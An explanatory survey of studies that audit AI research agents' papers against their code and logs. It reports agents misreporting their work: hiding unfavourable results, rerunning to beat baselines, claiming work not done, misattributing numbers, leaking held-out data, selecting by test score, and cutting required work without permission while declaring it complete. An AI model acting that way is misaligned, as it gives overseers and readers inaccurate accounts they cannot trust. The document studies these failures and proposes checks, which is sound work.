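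A search can have a similar bias without any misleading reruns. Jr. AI Scientist, the University of Tokyo research agent whose makers checked its papers against the code, tries to improve a published method. A person supplies the method's paper and code. A language model lists the method's limitations and proposes an idea, which Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, then implements.

The makers used three published papers, with the authors' permission. Two were about recognising images that belong to none of the categories a model knows, and one was about detecting whether a text was part of a language model's training data. This is a small sample, but the programs were real research code with many files, whereas The AI Scientist worked with a single file.

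The system has up to 50 attempts to improve its first working version, and it stops as soon as one runs without errors and beats the baseline. If every attempt were exactly as good as the baseline and each score varied independently by chance, the first attempt would beat a single baseline score half the time, and at least one of 50 would beat it 98 per cent of the time (50/51).

Some of these methods don't need random training. When the score is the same on every run, the rule can still favour a version that happens to suit the particular test examples. New runs can't reveal this, so the check has to use new data.

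The stopping rule can also distort the ablations that follow. Suppose the winning version scored 61.5 by luck and its true accuracy is 60. If the system removes a part that does nothing and runs the model again, the new score will tend to be about 60. Compared with the old score, the part will seem to have contributed 1.5 points. Rerunning the complete version alongside the reduced ones avoids this.

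The coding agent can read and write files but cannot run programs, so the surrounding system runs the finished script. This safeguard makes it harder for the agent to repeat a run until it gets a good score, as the InnovationEval agents did.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* reports finding no invented references, but warns of problems with choosing suitable citations, interpreting results and detecting invented descriptions. A paper written by the agent can therefore cite only real works and still cite one for a claim that the work does not support, or describe a procedure that the agent never carried out.

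An automated reviewer gave the papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 3.30 and 2.75 for the two versions of The AI Scientist. The makers warn that a system could learn to raise such scores without doing better research, so the scores are weak evidence that the proposed methods would beat their baselines in a new test.

### Correct results with wrong explanations

A gain can survive a second run even when the agent's explanation for it is wrong. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied this in a physics simulation where the correct mechanism was known. The task involved no neural network training, but it resembles the search for a component because an agent had to find a useful formula and explain why it worked.

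The simulation sent muons and electrons past a light detector in ice, and the agents had to tell the two kinds of particle apart by the arrival times of the light. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. This share is higher for muons because part of a muon's straight track sends a sharp burst of light at the detector.

Eulig ran 20 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 (five for each of four sets of instructions) and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. In four of the Claude trials and three of the Gemini trials, the agent reached a result that held on its own data, but the data contradicted the explanation the agent gave for it.

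In three of these cases, the agents mistakenly measured the share of photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's total duration instead of in a fixed one-nanosecond window. At 10 metres, the average share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produced the sharper burst. But within one nanosecond of the first photon, the share was higher for muons (0.37) than for electrons (0.17).

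The difference came from the number of photons. The median was 114 for an electron event and 14 for a muon event, and an event with more photons is more likely to include a very late one. If most of the light arrives within 20 nanoseconds, a single photon at 100 nanoseconds extends the first quarter of the event's duration to 25 nanoseconds, so nearly all the light falls inside it. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons, the difference disappeared.

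An agent that correctly rejected one explanation could still get the next one wrong. Eulig told five agents, incorrectly, that electrons should have the higher early share, and all five rejected the claim after looking at the data. One of them then chose the overall spread of arrival times as its main measure and claimed that muon light had a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table listed 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

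Eulig proposes a low-effort check that uses the agent's explanation to predict which way a result should go under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then compares that prediction with the data for those conditions. This check caught four of the seven cases. Recalculating the known good measure caught the other three, but that is possible only when someone already knows the answer. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the trials, and no one else classified them, so catching all seven cases does not show how many new errors the checks would catch.

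The idea also applies to machine learning. If adding Karpathy's missing multiplier helped because attention was too spread out, models that read longer texts should need a larger one. In the earlier example with tripled scores, going from 100 tokens to 1,000 lowers the relevant token's weight from 80 to 29 per cent. Training with several multipliers at two text lengths would test this. If the best multiplier were the same at both lengths, the explanation would need revision, but the speed gain would stand.

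### Research questions without a score to improve

Many research questions have no single number that an agent can improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions from unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data given to a tabular model differ from what is expected. One of each paper's authors graded the agent's version as if it were a conference submission.

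The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 for language-model use, and a separate GPU budget. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help.

Unlike the InnovationEval agents, these agents did not hide unfavourable results. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant cheating. In the personas project, the agent compared its method with a rival method given the same training budget, and gave up its main claim when the rival did better than expected. In the other project, a repeat on a second model seemed to overturn the agent's negative finding, but the agent then checked the statistics and found an error.

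The agents rejected ideas too quickly. They started with the most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and dropped it when the result was poor. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

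Small tests can hide real gains, just as selection can create false ones. Suppose a method adds 1 point of accuracy, and chance again moves each run by 1 point. If each method is run once, the better one will look no better than the baseline 24 per cent of the time. With five runs of each, this falls to about 6 per cent. An agent that drops an idea after one failed run will therefore discard some good ones. Both agents had the resources for more tests, as each finished with more than half of its language-model budget unspent.

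The evidence is limited to five runs: the two main ones, two pilots, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex system, which failed in similar ways. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account of the study, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that their known position on whether AI can speed up its own development could affect their research. To reduce this risk, they recruited collaborators with different views and published the reviews.

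It is not clear why these agents reported their results more honestly than those in InnovationEval. Both the models and the task differed. The InnovationEval agents had a score to beat and could get a higher one by repeating runs. These agents were writing a paper for expert readers, so they had no score to beat, and a negative result could still count as a finding.

### What a re-test has to hold equal

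A fair re-test of an agent's change gives the old and new versions the same tuning effort, number of seeds, selection rule and scale. The attention multiplier is a useful example because it is one small change with a specific reason behind it.

Tuning comes first because the multiplier changes the gradients in the attention layers, so the best learning rate may change too. If the agent tried 30 combinations of settings with the multiplier, it should also try 30 without it. Karpathy's overall result doesn't depend on equal tuning, because better tuning was part of the agent's task.

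Smaller gains take more seeds to confirm. A standard test that misses a real gain one time in five needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs of each version, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the gain. A gain as large as the standard deviation takes about 16 runs of each version, and a gain half as large takes about 64. Because large gains need fewer runs, a few repeats might be enough to show whether the full set of 20 changes speeds up training, but measuring each change separately could take hundreds.

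The selection rule has to be the same for both versions, and the tester should write it down before the runs begin. A rule such as "the average of all 16 runs at the final step" leaves the tester nothing to choose afterwards. "The best saved copy from each run" is also a fair rule, but its scores will be too high unless the chosen copies are scored on new data.

Equal scale means the same model size and training time. Counting training steps instead of time would favour slow methods, as it did Sol's in InnovationEval. For a larger model, the tester should retune both versions or neither, because a learning rate chosen for 12 layers may suit one version better than the other at 24 layers. If the multiplier still helps after equal retuning at both sizes, the gain probably comes from the multiplier itself.

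## 135 agent-written papers checked against their code and logs

The audits of The AI Scientist covered few papers, some of them picked by its makers. In October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues published a much larger check, *Into the Unknown*. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and a language model compared every paper with its code and logs. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because the text and the code disagreed. The exact total depends on the grader, since a second language model passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30.

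### Tasks set by scientists

Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up problems to their own papers. To their knowledge, nobody had published work on these problems. The problems come from computational science, including quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials. Only three count as scientific machine learning, though several others involve training a model.

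Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed description of the task. It had internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it so that it could review its work, for up to five rounds.

A paper had to meet three conditions:

- Integrity: the text matches the code, and the numbers match the logs.
- Completeness: the agent supplied all the required files and records.
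- Sufficiency: the work reaches the standard the scientist set.

Claude Opus 5, one of the models used by the nine agents, drafted detailed criteria for these conditions from the scientists' short proposals. The scientists then made 112 edits. In one case, Claude had written that a certain quantity in a chemistry network is larger when the network's predictions are worse. The scientist added that this holds when the quantity is used as a regulariser in the training loss. The agents could read all the requirements before they started.

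GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. Astra was also one of the nine agents, so it graded its own papers.

### Results by agent

The table shows the share of individual criteria that each agent met and how many of its 15 papers passed the integrity check. The last column combines completeness and sufficiency.

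| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Papers meeting all of them | Papers meeting at least 90% | Other criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 66.8% |
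| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 44.3% |

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into overlapping categories. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. In 23, the agent had used held-out data during development, which invalidates a transfer test. In only two papers did the agent present hard-coded values as computed results.

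Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed the same gradings by criterion and found a similar pattern. Papers failed the criteria on whether the text matches the code 52 per cent of the time, those on whether numbers trace to a record 38 per cent of the time, and the one on hard-coded values 1 per cent of the time.

Many of the mismatches were small. One agent reported 400 passes through the training data when it had logged 320, and another reported ten seeds when it had run nine. A third described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. This last error is the most serious for anyone reusing the method, because the results come from a model without the term.

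The papers that passed on integrity came from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed. This gap is mostly due to differences between agents. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and allowed for the task, run length made no detectable difference.

### The effect of all-or-nothing grading

A paper passes on integrity only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 18 per paper. If an agent met each one 95 per cent of the time, independently, only about 40 per cent of its papers would pass (0.95¹⁸). At Fable 5's rate of 66.5 per cent, fewer than one paper in a thousand would pass. The six zeros in the table are therefore unsurprising, and they don't show how much the agents differed in the share of criteria they met.

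However, the strict rule accounts for few of the 114 failures. If a paper had to meet only 90 per cent of its integrity criteria, 104 papers would still fail. The rule matters much more for the other two conditions.

| Condition | Papers meeting every criterion | Papers meeting at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | 1 | 15 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 12 |

Complete papers are rare partly because 128 papers lacked a required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the experiments or a training log for each seed. A missing log makes a result harder to check, but the result may still be correct. The judge found that 83 papers missed a scientific target and recorded no such failure for the other 52. It is fair to say that no paper was valid under the scientists' full list of requirements, but that doesn't mean all 135 projects failed scientifically.

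### A new switching function

One task asked for a switching function, another for a kernel and a third for a descriptor, all much like the components in the earlier cases. The researchers' published notes on individual runs describe in detail what went wrong.

The switching function belongs to a simulation of fast atoms colliding inside a solid. The simulation blends two formulas for the forces between atoms, one for ordinary conditions and one for extreme heat. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets the share of the second formula. In the original paper, λ is a sigmoid of the local temperature T,

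λ = 1/(1 + exp(−(T − T*)/σ)), where σ = T*/14,

and T* is the temperature at which the two formulas have equal shares. The scientist wanted to replace this rule of thumb with a function derived from physics. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed

λ = 1 − (1 − x)^1.931, where x ≈ √(347 · (T − 3,000))/5,802.

Temperatures are in kelvin. The code smooths x near 3,000 K and caps it at 1. With T* at 5,802 K, the sigmoid gives a weight of practically 1 at 10,000 K, while the new function gives 0.45.

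The agent wrote its function in two programming languages and compared the results at 40 temperatures. The largest difference was 0.0001185, above the agent's own limit of 0.0001, so the test printed "FAIL". The agent attributed the difference to rounding in the output file and declared the function validated.

An error this small would hardly affect a simulation, but the explanation is probably wrong. The output file keeps about six digits by default, which would produce differences of one or two millionths. The test script hard-codes constants such as 188 and 1.931 instead of reading them from the parameter file. Rounding in those constants is a more likely cause, and using the exact values would have confirmed or ruled it out in seconds.

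The task also required evidence that the new function keeps the simulation stable at higher collision energies than the sigmoid does. The agent had no time limit, but it cut back its simulations and relied on an indirect argument. It used temperatures from recorded simulations to calculate how much of the total weight came from atoms with λ above 0.9. The share was lower for the new function, which the agent treated as evidence of stability.

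The two formulas practically guarantee that result. The sigmoid passes 0.9 at about 6,700 K, and the new function at about 50,000 K. The calculation therefore confirms that the functions have different shapes, but it doesn't test whether the difference makes the simulation more stable. The agent later ran both at a higher energy, and both remained stable, so it never demonstrated an advantage for the new function. It also tested the sigmoid at only one value of T*, although the plan listed four.

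### A kernel and a descriptor

A Gaussian process predicts unknown values from known ones nearby, using a kernel that sets how closely the values at two points are related. If the kernel is exactly zero beyond some distance, the computer can skip most pairs of points, which makes very large datasets manageable. One task asked for a kernel suited to a new field. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the energy of short protein chains as they twist, and built a kernel for angles, which wrap around after a full turn.

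The agent was first supposed to show that its software worked by reproducing one of the original paper's results on handwritten digits or terrain heights. It reproduced a synthetic test instead, with errors of about 0.104 to 0.110 compared with the published 0.107, and later declared its own paper complete. The match is some evidence that the software worked, but not that it worked on either of the real datasets the scientist had specified. The notes record memory limits and software failures, so the agent may have had a practical reason for the substitution.

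The third task was to produce a learned descriptor, a list of numbers summarising where an atom's neighbours are, from which a formula can predict the energy. Claude Opus 5 produced one that needed 152 fitted coefficients instead of 1,595. According to its paper, it predicted the energy of tantalum more accurately and the forces about equally well.

The paper also stated that two design choices each made a difference of "an order of magnitude", but the measured ratio for one of them was about 3.2. The agent's own tests showed that different random starts changed the energy error by roughly a factor of three, so if the comparison used one run of each version, chance could account for most of that ratio. The agent's script checked 68 numbers in the paper against its logs and all 68 passed, but a script that looks for digits can easily miss a claim made in words.

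The same agent caught some of its other errors. For example, it had written that a version of the descriptor that ignores rotational symmetry was not competitive at any training set size, but it had tested that version only on the full training set. It noticed this, ran the missing tests, found that the version was competitive, and rewrote the passage.

### What the agents' own checks missed

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs by hand and looked for behaviour that might explain the failures. In 58 runs, the agent accepted a check that was too weak or ignored evidence against its result. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but described the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the work without permission.

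In one example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (here, weighting functions in a quantum algorithm) at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built its completion check from the script's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started.

On the same problem, Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to find a kernel whose number of operations grows more slowly than the baseline's as the required accuracy rises. Its kernel's operation count grew faster instead, with a fitted exponent of 2.08 compared with 1.56 for the baseline. The agent acknowledged this and rewrote the paper around another result, that its kernel needed about half to three-quarters as many operations as the baseline at the accuracies it tested. If the fitted exponents are right, this advantage will shrink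 at higher accuracy and eventually disappear.

The 58 runs include some in which the agent later corrected its mistake, so the 58 papers may not all contain an error of this kind. In a study of colour perception, for example, Claude Opus 5 declared its paper finished without some required confidence intervals, but later added them.

The researchers' own paper has similar errors. It gives the pool for the 64 runs as 105, which is the number of runs by seven agents, not nine. One passage also describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent with papers that passed on integrity. Both errors are probably left over from a draft written before the researchers added two agents.

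### Who checked what

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| The scientists | Set the goals, edited the criteria and later reviewed papers by three of the agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | Graded all 135 papers against their code and logs |
| Lee and colleagues | Read the records of 64 runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Graded 30 of the papers again |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand |

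The main test of Astra's grading is its agreement with the scientists, who reviewed the papers without knowing which agent had written each one. They made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and Astra's verdict agreed with all of them. They also listed 133 major weaknesses. The criteria covered 94 per cent of these, and Astra agreed with the scientists on 83 per cent of those covered.

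In one case, Astra and the scientist disagreed about the rationale for a descriptor. Astra accepted that the paper engaged with earlier research, because it compared its method with several others. The scientist objected that these comparisons were only "summaries of that work and not how it motivated the present work".

This test measures whether Astra detected faults that the scientists had noticed, not how many of the faults it reported were real. The scientists' questions also did not cover whether the text matched the code. Astra seems to have been wrong at least once. It reported that Claude Opus 5 had left out some of the data for other metals in the descriptor task without saying so, but the researchers checked the files and found the number of configurations stated in the paper.

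How many papers pass depends on the grader. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed six. It passed seven that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed. If the same proportions held for all 135 papers, about 50 would pass instead of 21, so most would still fail. No one has settled which judge was right about the eight papers they disagreed on.

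A judge may also favour models from its own company. Compared with Astra, Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though the difference between companies could be due to chance. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism by Astra is unlikely to be the whole reason those agents came out ahead.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the logs may be invented, or it may be a real result that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result, while 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else and six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about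 four in five unsupported numbers belong to another run, metric or experiment.

One agent reported an error of 0.045 for its new method, but that number was the standard deviation from a different run. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's score. Others presented the result from one seed as an average over several seeds.

The four-in-five figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one would usually match something. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately changed reported numbers by seven units in the last digit, about 88 per cent of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. One agent reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, and the only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which looks more like a coincidence than a real result in the wrong place.

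The better evidence for misattribution is that many of the matches have a plausible explanation, such as a baseline's score listed under the new method. The researchers say a few matches were coincidental but don't give a count for each pattern. The altered numbers were also close to real results, so they may have matched more often than invented numbers would. Misattribution is clearly common in these papers, but its exact share is uncertain.

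### Tracing numbers automatically

Searching the files for a reported number is a poor check for the same reason. It accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a provenance checker, a program that also tests whether a matching entry describes the right quantity. It uses no language model and works in four steps:

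1. It collects the numbers in the paper, along with the surrounding words or the table headings.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value.
3. It scores how many words the paper's context shares with the entry's label and file name.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly altered values. It certifies the original number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every altered value.

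The score is the number of shared words divided by √(a × b), where a is the number of different words in the two contexts together and b is the number in the paper's context. If the paper's context has ten different words, the entry's has six and they share four, the score is 4/√(12 × 10), or about 0.37.

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits` with a value of 0.87487. The match had a score of 0.38, and the checker certified the number. In another paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

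Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified in the labelled samples, 78 were traceable according to the human labels, a precision of 92 per cent. The checker certified 49 per cent of the traceable numbers and 13 per cent of the unsupported ones. Its precision also depends on the share of numbers that are traceable, which was about 75 per cent in these samples. At the same certification rates, precision would fall to about 79 per cent in a paper where only half the numbers were traceable.

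The checker misses many correct numbers. Of the 126 it did not certify, people traced 80 to the right source, so a missing certificate does not mean a number is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same matching entries, recognised 95 per cent of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. The two work well together, as 52 numbers passed both on data not used for tuning, and 51 of those were correct.

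Across 99 papers, the checker certified 76 per cent of Astra's numbers and 63 per cent of Sol's, but only 8 to 17 per cent for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that Astra's and Sol's numbers are more traceable. They rule out that the checker just finds those two agents' files easier to read, because in the labelled samples it recognised about half the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the others.

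But they had deliberately taken about 40 per cent of the labelled numbers from the certified ones, which would hide such a difference. If the checker certifies 63 per cent of Sol's numbers and is right about nine in ten of those, it must recognise well over half of Sol's traceable numbers. Across all agents, the adjusted share of traceable numbers it recognises is only about a third. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to how clearly the agents label their results. This could also explain why Opus 5.5 did well with the judge although the checker certified only 14 per cent of its numbers.

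Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into papers directly from the result files, which would prevent copying errors. Many of the agents already did this for some numbers. An agent can still insert the wrong entry, so each entry also needs a label that names the method, the metric and the run.

### An earlier measurement

*MLR-Bench* (2025) had already found a similar failure rate in research that was entirely about machine learning. Its 201 tasks came from workshops at three leading conferences. Language models did well at producing coherent ideas and well-structured papers, but coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 per cent of cases.

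In the later benchmark, 114 of the 135 papers (84 per cent) failed on integrity. Agents may still have improved since *MLR-Bench*, because the two benchmarks count different things. *MLR-Bench* counts papers with fabricated or invalid results, whereas a paper in the later benchmark could fail for a single wrong detail about its method. The later tasks also had stricter record-keeping requirements. Comparing agents within the later benchmark is more informative, because all nine had the same tasks and the same judge. Six failed on integrity in every paper, while GPT-6 Astra failed in four of its 15.

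## How well authors and reviewers can check such work

The language model that graded the 135 papers could open every file the agents had produced, but conference reviewers usually judge the paper, sometimes look at the code and rarely see the logs. In a 2025 test, a language model looking for faults in agents' research did no better than chance when it had only the paper, but was right about three times in four when it also had the code and logs. Editors can also question authors, some of whom can't explain what they submitted. Like agents' papers, published papers by human researchers often differ from their code.

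### What the paper, the code and the logs reveal

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four faults:

- choosing easy benchmarks
- data leakage, where test data influence training
- metric misuse, such as reporting only the most flattering measure
- selecting among finished experiments by their test scores

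Researchers invented a task that the language models could not have seen in training. A program has to use examples to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

To detect leakage of test labels into training, researchers testing The AI Scientist reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80 or 70 per cent, so a much higher score would be suspicious. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported 100 per cent three times and 97.48 per cent once. It had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, rather than training on the test labels. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this, so a reader with only the paper would have seen an excellent result.

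To test for the fourth fault, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores and left the others unchanged. An agent that selects by validation score would make the same choice as before. The AI Scientist had never chosen the experiment with the worst validation score, but after the reversal it did so 49 per cent of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1 to 10 per cent. The agents were therefore choosing partly by test score, which inflates the reported result just as picking the best of several equal runs does.

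The other two tests gave milder results. The AI Scientist favoured easy benchmarks when the task description listed previous best scores, and otherwise chose evenly among the benchmarks. Neither agent seemed to pick metrics because they gave flattering results, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the prompt mentioned first.

Luo and colleagues then gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects for each fault. Half the projects contained the fault, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

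| Fault | Correct, paper only | Correct, with code and logs | Faults caught, with code and logs | False alarms, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The scores for the paper alone are low partly because of the test's design. Leakage was rare in the agents' own work, so the researchers planted it by hand, changing the code and then the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the text stayed the same, neither a person nor a program could have found the leak in it. Real leaks sometimes leave traces in the text, as in The AI Scientist's arithmetic paper.

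The test also supplied the code and logs together, so it doesn't show how much each one adds. But a wrong data split or a mismatch between the code and the maths is visible in the code, while discarded runs usually appear only in the logs.

This auditor could not replace a human one, because its false-alarm rate is 30 per cent. If ten projects in 100 had a particular fault, it would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90. No people took the same test. In a single example of what people miss, workshop reviewers recommended The AI Scientist's paper on a regulariser without noticing that its code penalised something other than what the paper described.

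### Ideas before and after the experiments

A proposal gives reviewers even less to check than a finished paper. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much reviewers' opinions of an idea changed once someone had carried it out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out, without saying where it came from. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. All were new ways of prompting language models.

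The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who had access to the code, scored the papers, and their scores were compared with those earlier reviewers had given the same ideas.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
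|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but ended up scoring lower. The final gap could be due to chance, because 43 ideas are too few to confirm a difference of that size. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures.

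Si and colleagues attribute much of the fall to what the reviewers could see. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished project saw small gains, missing baselines and high computing costs. The AI proposals also included some impractical experiments. For six of these proposals, the researcher replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding these six did not change the conclusions.

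The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is harder to explain, because the methods had not changed. If reviewers had been stricter overall, the human ideas' novelty scores would have fallen too, but they stayed the same. Some AI proposals may have sounded newer than they were, and working code and comparisons may have made their resemblance to known methods easier to see. The study doesn't test this directly.

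For both groups, scores given before the experiments were mostly weak predictors of scores given afterwards. A persuasive rationale is therefore poor evidence that a method will work, even when experts judge the rationale. The study covers only prompting methods and a language model from 2024, so the gap may be larger or smaller for loss and activation functions, or for newer models.

### Asking authors about their own papers

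An editor can also find out whether the author could have checked the work. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how Nihar Shah tried this in August 2026 as an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Shah also worked on the test of the four faults.

Over two weeks, Shah informally picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and invited the authors to talk. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. Shah asked the other seven about their research problem, notation, claims and reasons for technical choices.

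| Result of the interview | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered every question | 1 |
| Explained the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

Each of the last three papers had a single author, so none of the three could say that a co-author had handled the difficult parts. Two of them seemed to have almost no real understanding of their papers. The third could not find where the paper supported several key results from its abstract.

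The author who answered everything had still made a serious error in one of the paper's main claims, which Shah found while reading it. The journal rejected all ten papers but invited this author to resubmit a corrected version. Understanding a paper lets an author check it, but doesn't show that the author did or that the paper is right.

The interviews don't prove that AI wrote any of the papers. An author could fail because they forgot details, were nervous, struggled with English or submitted another person's work. Two authors who failed the basic questions later emailed answers that Pangram, a detection program, classified as entirely AI-generated, but this is evidence only about the emails. Someone could also have an agent write a whole paper, study it carefully and pass. The results are weak evidence about TMLR's submissions in general, because Shah chose only from papers that were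 already facing rejection.

Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, about three hours each. In *greCAPTCHA* (2026), Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, including Shah, tried to automate the interviews. A language model writes questions about a paper and the author's stated contribution to it, then grades the answers. The questions include why the author made a particular choice and when the method would fail.

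To test the system, 31 researchers each answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar one. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper 90 per cent of the time. One participant had asked an AI system to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own. Another scored almost the same on both after five minutes of preparation.

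At the best threshold, the system would wrongly flag about 20 per cent of real authors. If ten of 100 authors didn't understand their papers and the system caught all ten, it would also flag about 18 of the other 90. Three participants did worse on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one, and three got questions about parts that a co-author had handled. Some real authors didn't understand the statistics in their own papers. Payan and colleagues therefore warn against treating a failed answer as proof of misconduct.

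The test is probably easier than the real task. Participants received the unfamiliar paper only a day in advance, whereas someone publishing an agent's paper would have weeks to prepare. Studying the paper that closely might be useful in itself, since the author could then find some of its mistakes.

### Tools that compare claims with evidence

Reading an unfamiliar program takes hours, so several groups have built tools that point people to the passages worth checking. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for authors still drafting a paper. A language model extracts the draft's claims and sorts them by the evidence they need. For a claim about the code, it checks the configuration files first and then the program itself. For example, if the text names AdamW as the optimiser and the configuration file names Adam, the tool reports both passages and prompts the author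 to confirm which is right. It classes this mismatch as a warning rather than an error, because the configuration file may be out of date. It reports an error if a component described in the text is missing from the code.

Lin and colleagues ran the tool on 30 drafts by 25 graduate students. It raised 1,299 issues, or about 43 per draft, and the students accepted 70.6 per cent of them as real. This figure covers all kinds of issues, including spelling and layout, so it doesn't measure how reliable the code check is. It also doesn't measure how many faults the tool missed, because that would require drafts with known errors.

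A tool that compares descriptions would have difficulty catching some of the faults in the earlier cases. For The AI Scientist's regulariser, it would have to detect that the variable `hidden_states` holds embeddings. The fault in ShinkaEvolve's penalty on neglected experts is even harder to catch, because code that matched the formula perfectly would still pass no gradient through the counts.

In *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) describe a system that uses 30 agents to write a paper from a finished study, while other programs and agents check each step. Each number has a short program that recalculates it from the raw results. To test the agents that check citations and claims, Nguyen and Bagci planted known errors in a finished paper. They pointed five citations at the wrong works and rewrote six claims to go beyond the evidence, in one case by extending a result from one dataset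 to two.

The agents found all 11 errors in each of three repetitions. They raised no false alarms on the unchanged citations and only two on the unchanged claims, of which each repetition had 19. But repeating the test on the same sentences adds little information, and an agent that misses a third of changed claims would still find all six about 9 per cent of the time.

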